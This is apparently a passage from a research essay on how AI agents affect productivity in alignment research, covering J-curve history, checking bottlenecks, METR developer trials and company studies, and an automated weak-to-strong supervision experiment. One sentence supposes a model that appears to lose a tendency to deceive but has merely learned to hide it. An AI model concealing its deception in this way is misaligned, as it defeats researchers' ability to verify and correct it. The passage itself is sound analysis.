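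A third estimate is far larger, at 44%. McElheran and colleagues tried to separate the effect of AI from the reasons plants adopt it by using the fact that plants were more likely to adopt AI if their managers did not report a lack of AI expertise. This method measures the effect only on plants whose decision depended on that expertise, about 3% of the sample. These plants tended to have digitised less of their information than others, so they were probably badly prepared, and 44% is not a sensible guess for a typical adopter. The estimate would also be wrong if managers who saw no skills gap ran their plants worse in other ways. The researchers checked for this in two groups where managers' answers did not predict AI use, and found no significant link between those answers and productivity.

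The losses seem to be real, not just a product of uncounted investment. Plants that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Plants at least 25 years old did worst, and about half of their loss came from giving up management practices that had worked. In particular, fewer ordinary workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. A plant that had relied on its workers to notice problems became less able to notice them when it brought in AI.

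Firms that were using AI by 2017 then grew faster in sales, employment and labour productivity up to 2021. This growth completes the J-curve, but the data don't record when each firm adopted AI, so nobody can calculate how long the dip lasted. The later figures also include only firms that survived until 2021, and firms with better prospects may have been more willing to adopt AI.

### Productivity in 2026

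National productivity figures still show neither a dip nor a boom. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, near the bottom of its range over the previous two years. That is faster growth than in the early 1990s and slower than in the late 1990s. The figure alone is weak evidence about AI, because a recession, a change in the workforce or a wave of investment can easily move it by as much.

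Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the wait to continue. They call AI transformative and think its abilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Their argument fits the history of electric factories better than that of steam, where the technology itself was the main obstacle. Alignment research could be slowed both by people and organisations and by the technology, since agents are still weak at choosing which experiments to run.

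### Would a research team wait as long?

The 40-year lag for electricity is a poor guide to how long one team will wait for a payoff, because much of it was the time thousands of factories took to adopt motors. A factory that rebuilt early could benefit early, and a team of ten researchers is more like a single factory. The plants in the AI survey are therefore a better comparison, and they suggest a lag of a few years at most.

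A research team could probably adapt faster than those plants. It has no buildings to replace, it can rent its computers, and it doesn't have to keep using old code for 20 years to recover the cost. Teams can also copy one another's harnesses, as British factories copied American factories. An AI agent can even write a good part of its own harness, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. A team that only needed new tools could plausibly get through the productivity dip in months.

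Checking is likely to take longer. The older plants lost productivity partly because they dropped routines that had helped workers notice problems, and an established alignment team has similar routines. A junior researcher who runs an experiment by hand may see that half the model's answers are blank. If an agent runs it and returns only an average score, perhaps nobody will read the answers. The team could add regular spot checks, but it would first have to realise that running experiments by hand had helped it catch such problems.

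Good judgement is also scarce. American factories could hire workers whom high schools had already educated. Alignment teams have no comparable supply of people who can tell a promising experiment from a misleading one, and training them takes years. If AI agents acquire that judgement, the shortage could end quickly. Until they do, alignment teams may be in the position of a mill owner in 1800, who had to wait for a better steam engine however much he reorganised.

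Agreement on standards could take longer still, because no team can settle them alone. Managers of a bolt factory in 1900 knew what a good bolt was and could count how many the factory made. Alignment researchers don't yet agree on what evidence would show that an advanced model is safe, and developers and regulators will have to accept the standard too. Britain's national grid shows how slow such coordination can be even when the technology already works. Parliament didn't create a central electricity board until 1926, more than 40 years after the first power stations. Engineers then built most of the grid between 1929 and 1933. Once alignment researchers had a shared standard of evidence, AI agents might also help them meet it quickly.

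Historians' choice of examples is also a problem. Steam, electricity and computers are famous because they paid off. A fair test would include technologies that firms reorganised around and then abandoned, some of which would probably show a dip in productivity with no recovery. Even among the successes, David and Wright warn against predicting the path of computers from that of electric motors, though the two spread at similar rates in their early years.

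## Models of bottlenecks in research

A team's output could disappoint after it adopts AI agents because the payoff is delayed, but also because of a lasting bottleneck, a step that agents don't speed up. In alignment research the obvious candidate is checking, which could first lower output and then limit how far it recovers.

### Time spent checking

Suppose a sound result used to take a researcher 100 hours, including 30 hours of checking. Agents do the other 70 hours of work three times as fast, in about 23 hours. But the researcher didn't write the code or watch the experiment run, so checking takes three times as long, or 90 hours. Each result now takes about 113 hours, and output falls by about 12%.

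If the old time per result counts as 1, the new time is

T = (1 − v)/s + v × m

Here v is the share of time that originally went into checking, s is the speed-up on all other work, and m is the factor by which checking time per result has grown. Output is 1/T times its old level. In the example, v is 0.3 and both s and m are 3, so T = 0.7/3 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.13. With these values of v and s, output falls only if m exceeds about 2.6, so a moderate increase in checking would not cause a dip.

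Later output depends mostly on m. If better tools bring checking back to 30 hours, m returns to 1 and output rises to 1.9 times its old level, as in a J-curve. If m stays at 3, agents that did the other work ten times as fast would leave output only 3% above its old level, and even infinitely fast agents would raise it only 11% above that level. Two teams with the same dip in their first quarter could therefore have very different output later.

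Checking limits output even when it takes no longer than it used to. With m at 1 and unlimited s, T is 0.3, so output can reach at most 3.3 times its old level. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. To raise the limit, the team has to make checking faster than it was before agents arrived. Halving checking time to 15 hours would double the limit to 6.7 times the old level.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that the cost of human verification limits growth across the whole economy more than the cost of automation does.

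### Replacing one kind of work with another

The formula assumes that every result needs a fixed amount of checking, however little work everything else takes. This assumption may be too strict. An agent that repeats an experiment with twenty random seeds saves a researcher some time wondering whether the first result was luck. But the extra runs don't help if the score measures the wrong thing.

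Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which people change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%. If σ is zero, people need the inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either eventually limits output. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other.

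Small differences in σ can move the ceiling a long way. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a range of tasks, some of which only people can do. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output cannot exceed

(share of tasks only people can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the people would produce alone. If that share is 30% and σ is zero, the ceiling is 3.3, just as in the checking formula. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, it is about 22. In both cases, running more agents brings the team closer to the ceiling but doesn't raise it. Only a fall in the human-only share does that.

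Most economists who have modelled the automation of research find, in some form, that the steps hardest to improve hold back the rest. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several of these models. It also cites an exception, a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) describes how limits like this can produce "growth spurts", where AI improves one component of a system and progress stalls on another. Suppose training a model requires two procedures that cost the same. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to that procedure can't make training more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where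 results take few resources to verify, which suggests that progress will stall on work that takes many resources to verify.

### What eight times as much code implies

Researchers can test these models on a real research organisation, Anthropic, where merged code per contributor has risen eightfold. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, estimated how much additional research this increase might represent.

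Kwa starts with a Cobb-Douglas production function, the standard model with σ equal to 1:

Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

Y is research output, C is code, N is everything else a researcher produces, and β is the share of time that went into coding before AI. If N stays the same and C rises eightfold, Y rises by a factor of 8^β. Kwa takes β to be about half, which gives √8, or about 2.83. This is a serial uplift, meaning AI is as useful as making every researcher 2.83 times as fast at everything.

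One might expect the answer to depend heavily on σ, since extra code is worth little if other work is holding the research back. For any other value of σ, Kwa's formula for the uplift U is

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

where g is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. With σ at zero, this is the checking formula again, with m equal to 1. Kwa has no direct measure of g. But if researchers divide their time in the most productive way, the increase in code output, M, equals g^σ / U^(σ − 1). Setting M to 8 therefore fixes both g and U for each value of σ.

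| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with σ because two effects nearly cancel. When σ is 0.5, extra code is worth less, so researchers cut their coding time from half the week to about a sixth. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they need AI to make coding 23 times as fast, but they also have far more time for other work. When σ is 2, extra code is worth more, so researchers spend most of the week coding. The longer hours explain part of the eightfold rise in code, so AI must have sped up coding by less.

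The cancellation is a coincidence of the number eight. For values of σ near 1,

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

and the bracket is zero when ln M is 2, which makes M about 7.4. Had code output risen twentyfold, the estimate would be 4.5 with σ at 1 but only 3.4 with σ at 0.5.

The cancellation doesn't help with forecasting. Substitutability (σ) hardly affects the estimate of today's uplift, but it largely determines how much more there is to gain. If coding took no time, the uplift in Kwa's model could reach at most 2 with σ at 0 and 4 with σ at 0.5, and it would have no limit with σ at 1.

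Kwa also uses the figure to argue against a strict bottleneck. If σ were zero, researchers would have no reason to write more code than the rest of their work could use, and code output could have at most doubled. Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5, because lower values would require coding to be implausibly fast and researchers to do hardly any of it.

This reasoning assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa gives several reasons why it might not be:

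- AI may speed up routine code more than the code that matters most. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7.
- AI may use more lines to do the same job. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83, combined with the adjustment for routine code, gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.
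- Researchers may write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another.
- They may also spend too much time coding because it has become more fun, whereas the model assumes that they always use their time well.

Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. If AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and about half the code has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. The Cobb-Douglas model would then give an uplift of only 1.6. Kwa's model also leaves out any help AI gives outside coding. A speed-up of 1.3 on the remaining work would raise the basic estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5.

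Someone who already believes that judgement is the bottleneck could conclude from the eightfold increase in code that researchers are writing a lot of code they don't need. Kwa's figures can't rule this out, because they rest on the assumption that researchers use their time sensibly. The time-tracking that Chan and colleagues propose would help settle this, as would records of how much of the code anyone uses later.

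### Computing power for experiments

Researchers also need computing power, or compute, to test their ideas. If a company makes its researchers four times as fast, they may end up waiting for compute.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses this to estimate how much faster researchers must have become. Cotra starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities progress has roughly doubled in speed. That progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so if better algorithms account for the whole acceleration, they must be arriving more than twice as fast. Cotra assumes two to three times as fast.

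Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas model, so progress on algorithms is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. With no extra compute, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so progressing 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes more and more labour. Cotra guesses that the labour uplift needed today is about 10 times, with wide uncertainty.

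Cotra's figure is four times Kwa's central estimate. Kwa used code from the second quarter of 2026 and assumed no help outside coding, while Cotra's figure covers all research work several months later. Even so, the gap shows how imprecisely the evidence lets us estimate the uplift.

Cotra's answer is sensitive to the weights. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45, and attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms. With these values, doubling the pace of progress requires a labour uplift of about 5.3. But Redwood Research considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the required uplift falls from about 21 at 0.3 to about 3.7 at 0.7.

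The estimates also depend on whether experiment compute stayed on its old path. In a later essay, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that a company with faster researchers would have bought them more compute. In Redwood Research's model, if compute had grown in step with the uplift, a labour uplift of 2.5 would have been enough to double progress. Tadepalli calculates that in that case AI's share of the acceleration falls below half, whereas METR put it at about 80%.

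Economists have tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute, but have not yet succeeded. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, from data on spending and staff at four AI companies. When they treated compute as a simple quantity, σ was 2.58, which implies that more research labour could make up for a shortage of compute. When they instead counted how many near-frontier experiments the compute could run, σ was about zero. They had only 27 yearly observations, and had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute.

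*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that with unlimited labour and no additional compute, progress could at most double in speed if σ is 0.5, but could become 32 times as fast if σ is 0.83. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* guessed that abundant AI labour would speed up progress by 2 to 20 times. They expected the time needed for experiments to limit the gain, but thought AI could learn more from the same compute by catching subtle bugs and stopping unpromising runs early.

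Capabilities research, at least, has not clearly hit a bottleneck yet. In a July note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) list data, experiments and several kinds of compute as possible bottlenecks, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's report on Anthropic as finding no bottleneck so far.

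### What differs in alignment research

Compute may be less of a constraint for much alignment work than for capabilities work. A team can run many experiments as small as those in Chen and colleagues' study. If labour has an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.3, a fourfold labour uplift raises output by 2.6 times instead of 1.5. Compute is more of a constraint for experiments on the largest models, because alignment researchers have to compete for machines with colleagues who are training the next model.

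Coding probably takes up less of the work, at least for conceptual researchers. In Kwa's basic model, producing eight times as much code implies an uplift of about 1.5 for someone who spent a fifth of the week coding before AI, compared with 2.8 for someone who spent half the week on it.

The biggest difference is likely to be how hard the results are to check. An engineer who makes a training run cheaper can see the saving on the bill, but an alignment researcher who seems to have removed a model's tendency to deceive has to find out whether the model merely learned to hide it. The table below applies the checking formula to three invented kinds of project in which agents make everything except checking three times as fast.

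| Kind of project | Share of old time spent checking | Output if checking takes twice as long | Output if checking takes as long as before | Ceiling with unlimited speed-up elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method with an automatic score | 10% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Experiment that needs careful reading | 30% | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Safety case for a new model | 60% | 0.75 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

*Old output = 1. The ceiling assumes checking takes as long as before.*

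Only the safety case has a dip, and its potential gain afterwards is also the smallest. A team that works on all three kinds of project could report a higher total while producing fewer safety cases than before.

Alignment researchers disagree about how long this lasts. The forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two views. On the additive view, the field needs a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter much whether people or AI do it. On the multiplicative view, people increasingly manage AI researchers, so total output depends on human understanding multiplied by AI effort. On that view, more AI researchers add little if people can't judge their work.

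One respondent to the post doubts that human supervision will be the bottleneck for long. They expect the harder limit to be that developers can't safely use their most capable models at all until methods for overseeing AI improve. They recommend working on those methods now, since this would also help with every other problem. The post's author answers that nobody can scientifically estimate the chance of catastrophe that such methods are supposed to keep low. If so, the missing step is conceptual, and better tools for reading transcripts would not provide it.

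### Telling a lag from a bottleneck

Unlike a bottleneck, a lag shrinks as a team's tools and habits mature. The hours of checking per sound result are a better guide to which one a team faces than total output, which faster agents can raise for a while in either case. In the example at the start of this section, checking rises from 30 hours per sound result to 90 when the team adopts agents. If the cause is a lag, that figure should gradually fall back towards 30 over the following quarters. If it is a bottleneck, the figure will stay near 90 while the time for everything else keeps falling.

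The team would have to recheck a random sample of accepted results, since checking time also falls when reviewers get tired and approve things too easily. It would also need to separate the effect of its own tools from that of better models. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that automating one step may pay off only once AI is good enough to handle the neighbouring steps too. Checking time could therefore stay flat for a year and drop in the week a new model comes out, however well the team had organised itself. Running the old model with the current tools would show whether the tools or the new model caused the drop.

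## Trials and company records from software development

Programmers do much of the same work as experimental alignment researchers, such as writing code, running it, debugging it and asking colleagues to check it. Programmers' tools log almost every step, so economists can track AI's effects on programming more closely than its effects on any kind of research. If AI agents usually cause productivity to dip and then recover, software developers should be among the first to show that pattern.

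### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

The best-known evidence of a productivity loss, now dated, comes from a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 participants worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because developers wrote their lists before the flip, they could not raise their measured output with AI just by splitting one task into two. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old.

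Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), so they achieved about 16% less per hour. This loss was probably real and not an artifact of measurement, because the developers were fixing bugs and adding features, not building tools for later. When they could use AI, they wrote 47% more code per hour they had expected the task to take, but the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who said AI had led them to do more than the task required were slowed down less than the others.

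Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The slowdown was worse on the kinds of task they knew best.
- The projects were large, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code, and AI sometimes made stray changes in the wrong place.
- AI lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line kept the software compatible with an older version.
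- Its output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to its code.
- They expected AI to help, so they kept using it when it didn't.

The evidence for any one of these is weak because the study had only 16 people. Screen recordings show that developers spent about 9% of their time on AI tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it.

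### Whether inexperience caused the loss

If the slowdown was the start of a J-curve, it should have shrunk as developers learned to use the tools. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before the trial, but those who had were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks also made little difference, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of use.

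The estimated speed-up for developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience is roughly zero, based on two people. One worked about 25% faster with AI, which on its own looks like the rising part of a J-curve. The other, whom AI slowed down, was counted as experienced only after the paper came out, when they told the researchers that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial.

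A lack of basic skill therefore probably doesn't explain the loss. The trial is much weaker evidence about slower kinds of adjustment, since 50 hours is little more than a working week. Nobody reorganised a project around AI by writing down the project's unwritten rules or adding tests that an agent could run. The developers added AI to their existing way of working, much as the mill in Taftville attached an electric motor to its old shafts.

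### Feeling faster while working more slowly

Before the trial, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, when it had actually increased it by 19%. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with 34 economists forecasting a 39% cut and 54 machine-learning specialists forecasting 38%.

The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest, but they were wrong about the effect of AI. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter, though others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor.

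A team's productivity could therefore dip without the team noticing. Its researchers would report getting more done, and a manager who relied on surveys would have no reason to change anything. Anthropic's survey, in which staff estimated their output at about four times what it would be without AI, has the same problem. If staff overestimated by a factor of about 1.5, as participants in METR's trial did, the gain would still be large. But nobody knows whether people's errors grow with the gains they report.

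### METR's follow-up

In February, METR (2026) published results from a second study, which began in August 2025 and included ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result shows by itself that AI helped.

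METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would bar them from using it on half their tasks. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

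A study can understate the time AI saves if developers keep out the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to two hours each, which reduces the total from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If the developer keeps the last two tasks out of the study, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10%.

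Other changes made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some participants were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, and then struggled to say how long either had taken.

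Practice is only one possible reason for the move from a 19% loss to an 18% saving, which resembles a J-curve. Models also improved between the two studies, agents that could carry out whole tasks became common, and six of the original 16 developers were missing from the second study. Returning developers seemed to gain more than new ones, as they would if experience mattered, but the intervals for the two groups overlap widely and the groups worked on different projects. To separate the effect of learning from that of better models, researchers would have to vary both, for instance by giving experienced users the early-2025 model again. If it still slowed them down, the newer models would account for most of the improvement.

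METR is considering running shorter experiments with higher pay, using fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. An alignment team that already depends on agents would have the same trouble finding a control group.

### Finished work at 718 firms

Trials like METR's measure how long individual tasks take, while company records can show whether faster coding leads to more finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms using data from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all, which assumes that the firms would otherwise have followed similar trends. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and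 pilot projects took.

Agents raised the number of lines of code by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that a colleague reviews before it joins the main code. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the issues and larger projects that teams completed. These counts rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Finished work therefore grew at most two-fifths as much as lines of code. Chen and Stratton also used a model that predicts how long an issue should take to check whether firms were taking on harder issues, and found no sign of this.

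The delay came at code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

These results suggest there was no large dip. If the estimated effect is positive and the upper limit of a symmetric interval is 12%, the lower limit must be above −12%, though a smaller fall is possible. The headline estimates also give only one average effect for each kind of tool, so output could have fallen in the first months and risen later.

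An early version of the study, covering 500 firms, came out in January 2026 and found no significant increase in features shipped. Jellyfish suggested that it might be too soon to see one. By August the study covered more firms and included data up to March, and still found no significant increase. This is weak evidence against a lag of a few months. It is almost no evidence for or against a lag of two years, because the first widely used coding agents appeared only in early 2025.

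One set of company figures does show a decline. O'Reilly cites an analysis of 28 million CircleCI runs, which automatically build and test software. Overall activity rose 59%, but activity on the main branch, where finished code goes, fell 7% for the median team. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. A productivity dip would look like this, but the figures don't show whether AI caused the decline or whether teams recover from it.

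### From code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced AI's effects through more stages of production. They compared each of over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Once developers had autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone, they made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) but only 30% more releases (versions packaged for people to use).

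The table shows the separate effects of autocomplete and of agents that work alongside developers, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside developers |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor x and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

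y = [θ × x^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − θ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here θ is the weight on the previous stage's output, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. The formula is then y = (0.75/x³ + 0.25)^(−1/3). With 3.28 times as many lines of code, it predicts 1.54 times as many files. Applying it four more times, each time to the previous result, gives 9% more releases, close to the 10% in the table.

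With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Agents that work alongside developers raised them by 20%, so they must be doing more than writing code. Demirer and colleagues conclude the same because the model underestimates these agents' effect on the middle stages by about two-thirds. As AI takes on later stages, the bottleneck moves to stages further along, and more of the gain could reach finished software.

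These percentages describe the average developer on GitHub, who may write code only occasionally. Going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain, as does going from 50 to 100. Agents working alongside developers raised commits by 62% among the most active quarter, who are more like full-time researchers, and by 217% among the least active quarter.

More releases also didn't lead to more use. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but their total ratings in the first three months, a rough measure of use, did not rise. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. If they are poor, this is close to the empty gain, a rise in the count without a rise in useful output.

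### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement.

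Little changed when the company set the target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then grew as they used it more. He et al. compared developers only with coworkers in the same month, and estimate that AI had raised individual output by a factor of about 1.5 by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, among both users and non-users of AI. Better models or automated code review could explain some of it, so AI's full effect on the company is somewhere between a factor of 1.5 and 2.1.

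The rise was slow partly because developers started using AI at different times. Some used it before the announcement, but many began in the months after it, so the company's average would have climbed gradually even if each developer had benefited as soon as they started. Much of the long national lag for electric motors had the same cause.

The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so the developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But reviewers couldn't keep up, because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which doubled the number each reviewer handled. The company relied increasingly on automated review, which went from covering 19% of pull requests to 84%. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

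The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. This is reassuring, but developers only reverse a change when somebody notices a problem, and people were now reviewing a smaller share of the changes. The reversal rate also doesn't capture code that works today but will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out a gradual decline.

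The company was also close to an ideal case for gains from AI, with no limit on AI spending and many new projects. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but the estimated increase in older ones was 12% and not statistically significant.

### Whether the gains grow with time

If the effect of AI follows a J-curve, it starts below zero and then rises. The table shows how the estimates changed after people began using the tools.

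| Tool and measure | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete: commits | +61% | +40% | +36% |
| Agents working alongside developers: commits | +115% | +90% | +109% |
| Claude Code only: commits | +186% | +140% | +199% |
| Agents working alone: commits by the agents | +85% | +44% | +34% |
| The company with the target: pull requests | +32% | +27% | +41% |

*The first four rows, from Demirer and colleagues, cover weeks 1–10, 11–20 and 21–30. The last row, from He and colleagues, gives the effect at three, six and nine months.*

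None of these effects starts below zero. Most begin with a burst of activity, which Demirer and colleagues attribute partly to people trying out a new tool and partly to people adopting tools when they are already busy. Releases instead build up gradually over the 30 weeks. This is a delayed payoff without a lasting dip, and the delay probably reflects the time it takes to turn new code into a release.

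Commits and pull requests are also poor measures for detecting a dip in productivity. A developer who spends a month writing tests and instructions for agents produces many of both, so the count can rise while work on the product stalls. The number of finished projects would be more likely to show the loss. Chen and Stratton found a small average effect on finished projects, which could combine an early fall with a later gain.

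The two studies in the table support different explanations for why some gains grow. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growth to better models. They found that, among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gain shrank and levelled off under Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose model barely changed, showed no such rise. In the study by He and colleagues, output rose with each developer's accumulated use of AI, and AI users gained no more than non-users after any of three model releases.

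Neither study is conclusive. After the last of those releases, only 36 developers at the company were still working without AI, too few for a precise comparison. Productive developers also accumulate AI-written code faster, so heavy use may partly result from high output. Autocomplete takes little skill to use, so the lack of later growth with autocomplete doesn't show that people have nothing to learn about agents. Practice and better models may also work together, if experienced users were the ones who knew what to try when Opus 4.5 was released.

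### How far programming resembles alignment research

These results apply most directly to the code behind alignment experiments. Much of that code is new and fairly short, the kind AI helps programmers with most. METR's 2025 trial studied expert maintainers working on old projects, so it is a poor guide to how much AI helps a researcher write a new experiment. It may be a better guide for a researcher who has to modify a company's main training code, where a small mistake can ruin an expensive run.

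Alignment researchers can also skip some of the stages that delay software releases. Colleagues can use a finding the same day, without waiting for an app store or a release schedule. A larger share of the gain in code could therefore lead to completed experiments than led to software releases.

Drawing reliable conclusions from alignment experiments is harder than reviewing software. A software reviewer mainly checks whether a change works and whether others can maintain it, and automated tests can do part of this. If the reviewer misses a bug, a customer may complain within days. An alignment reviewer also has to judge whether the experiment measures the right thing. If the reviewer gets this wrong, no customer will report the mistake, and the team may keep building on the result.

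The software company handled its extra pull requests partly with more human review, but mostly by shifting review to automated tools. An alignment team under the same pressure could let agents review one another's experiments, and its count of finished studies would probably rise just as quickly. But the company could at least check how many changes its developers had reversed. Alignment researchers seldom withdraw a finding unless someone repeats the experiment, and a team that is short of time for review will probably be short of time to repeat experiments too.

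## Experiments in which AI agents do alignment research

Several experiments have tested whether AI agents can do alignment research. On problems with a clear score, agents progressed rapidly and overtook human researchers within hours or days, with no sign of an initial dip in productivity. But the experimenters began timing only after they had chosen a problem, built the tests and got a harness working, and a dip would most likely come during that preparation.

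### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The problem in Anthropic's April 2026 experiment was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. The strong model has to learn the task from the teacher's imperfect answers without copying the errors. This stands in for a situation people may one day face, when they have to train AI systems more capable than they are and some of their feedback is wrong.

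Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe the details. The teacher had about half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the student had four billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student's result − teacher's result) / (best possible result − teacher's result)

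The best possible result is what the student achieves when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time and the student could reach 80%. If the student reaches 75%, the score is 15/20, or 0.75.

The two researchers spent a week tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, then reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work over five days. This cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 per agent-hour. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, so the agents had about seven times as much working time. At that price the extra hours hardly matter in practice, but the result doesn't show that an agent gets more done in an hour than a person.

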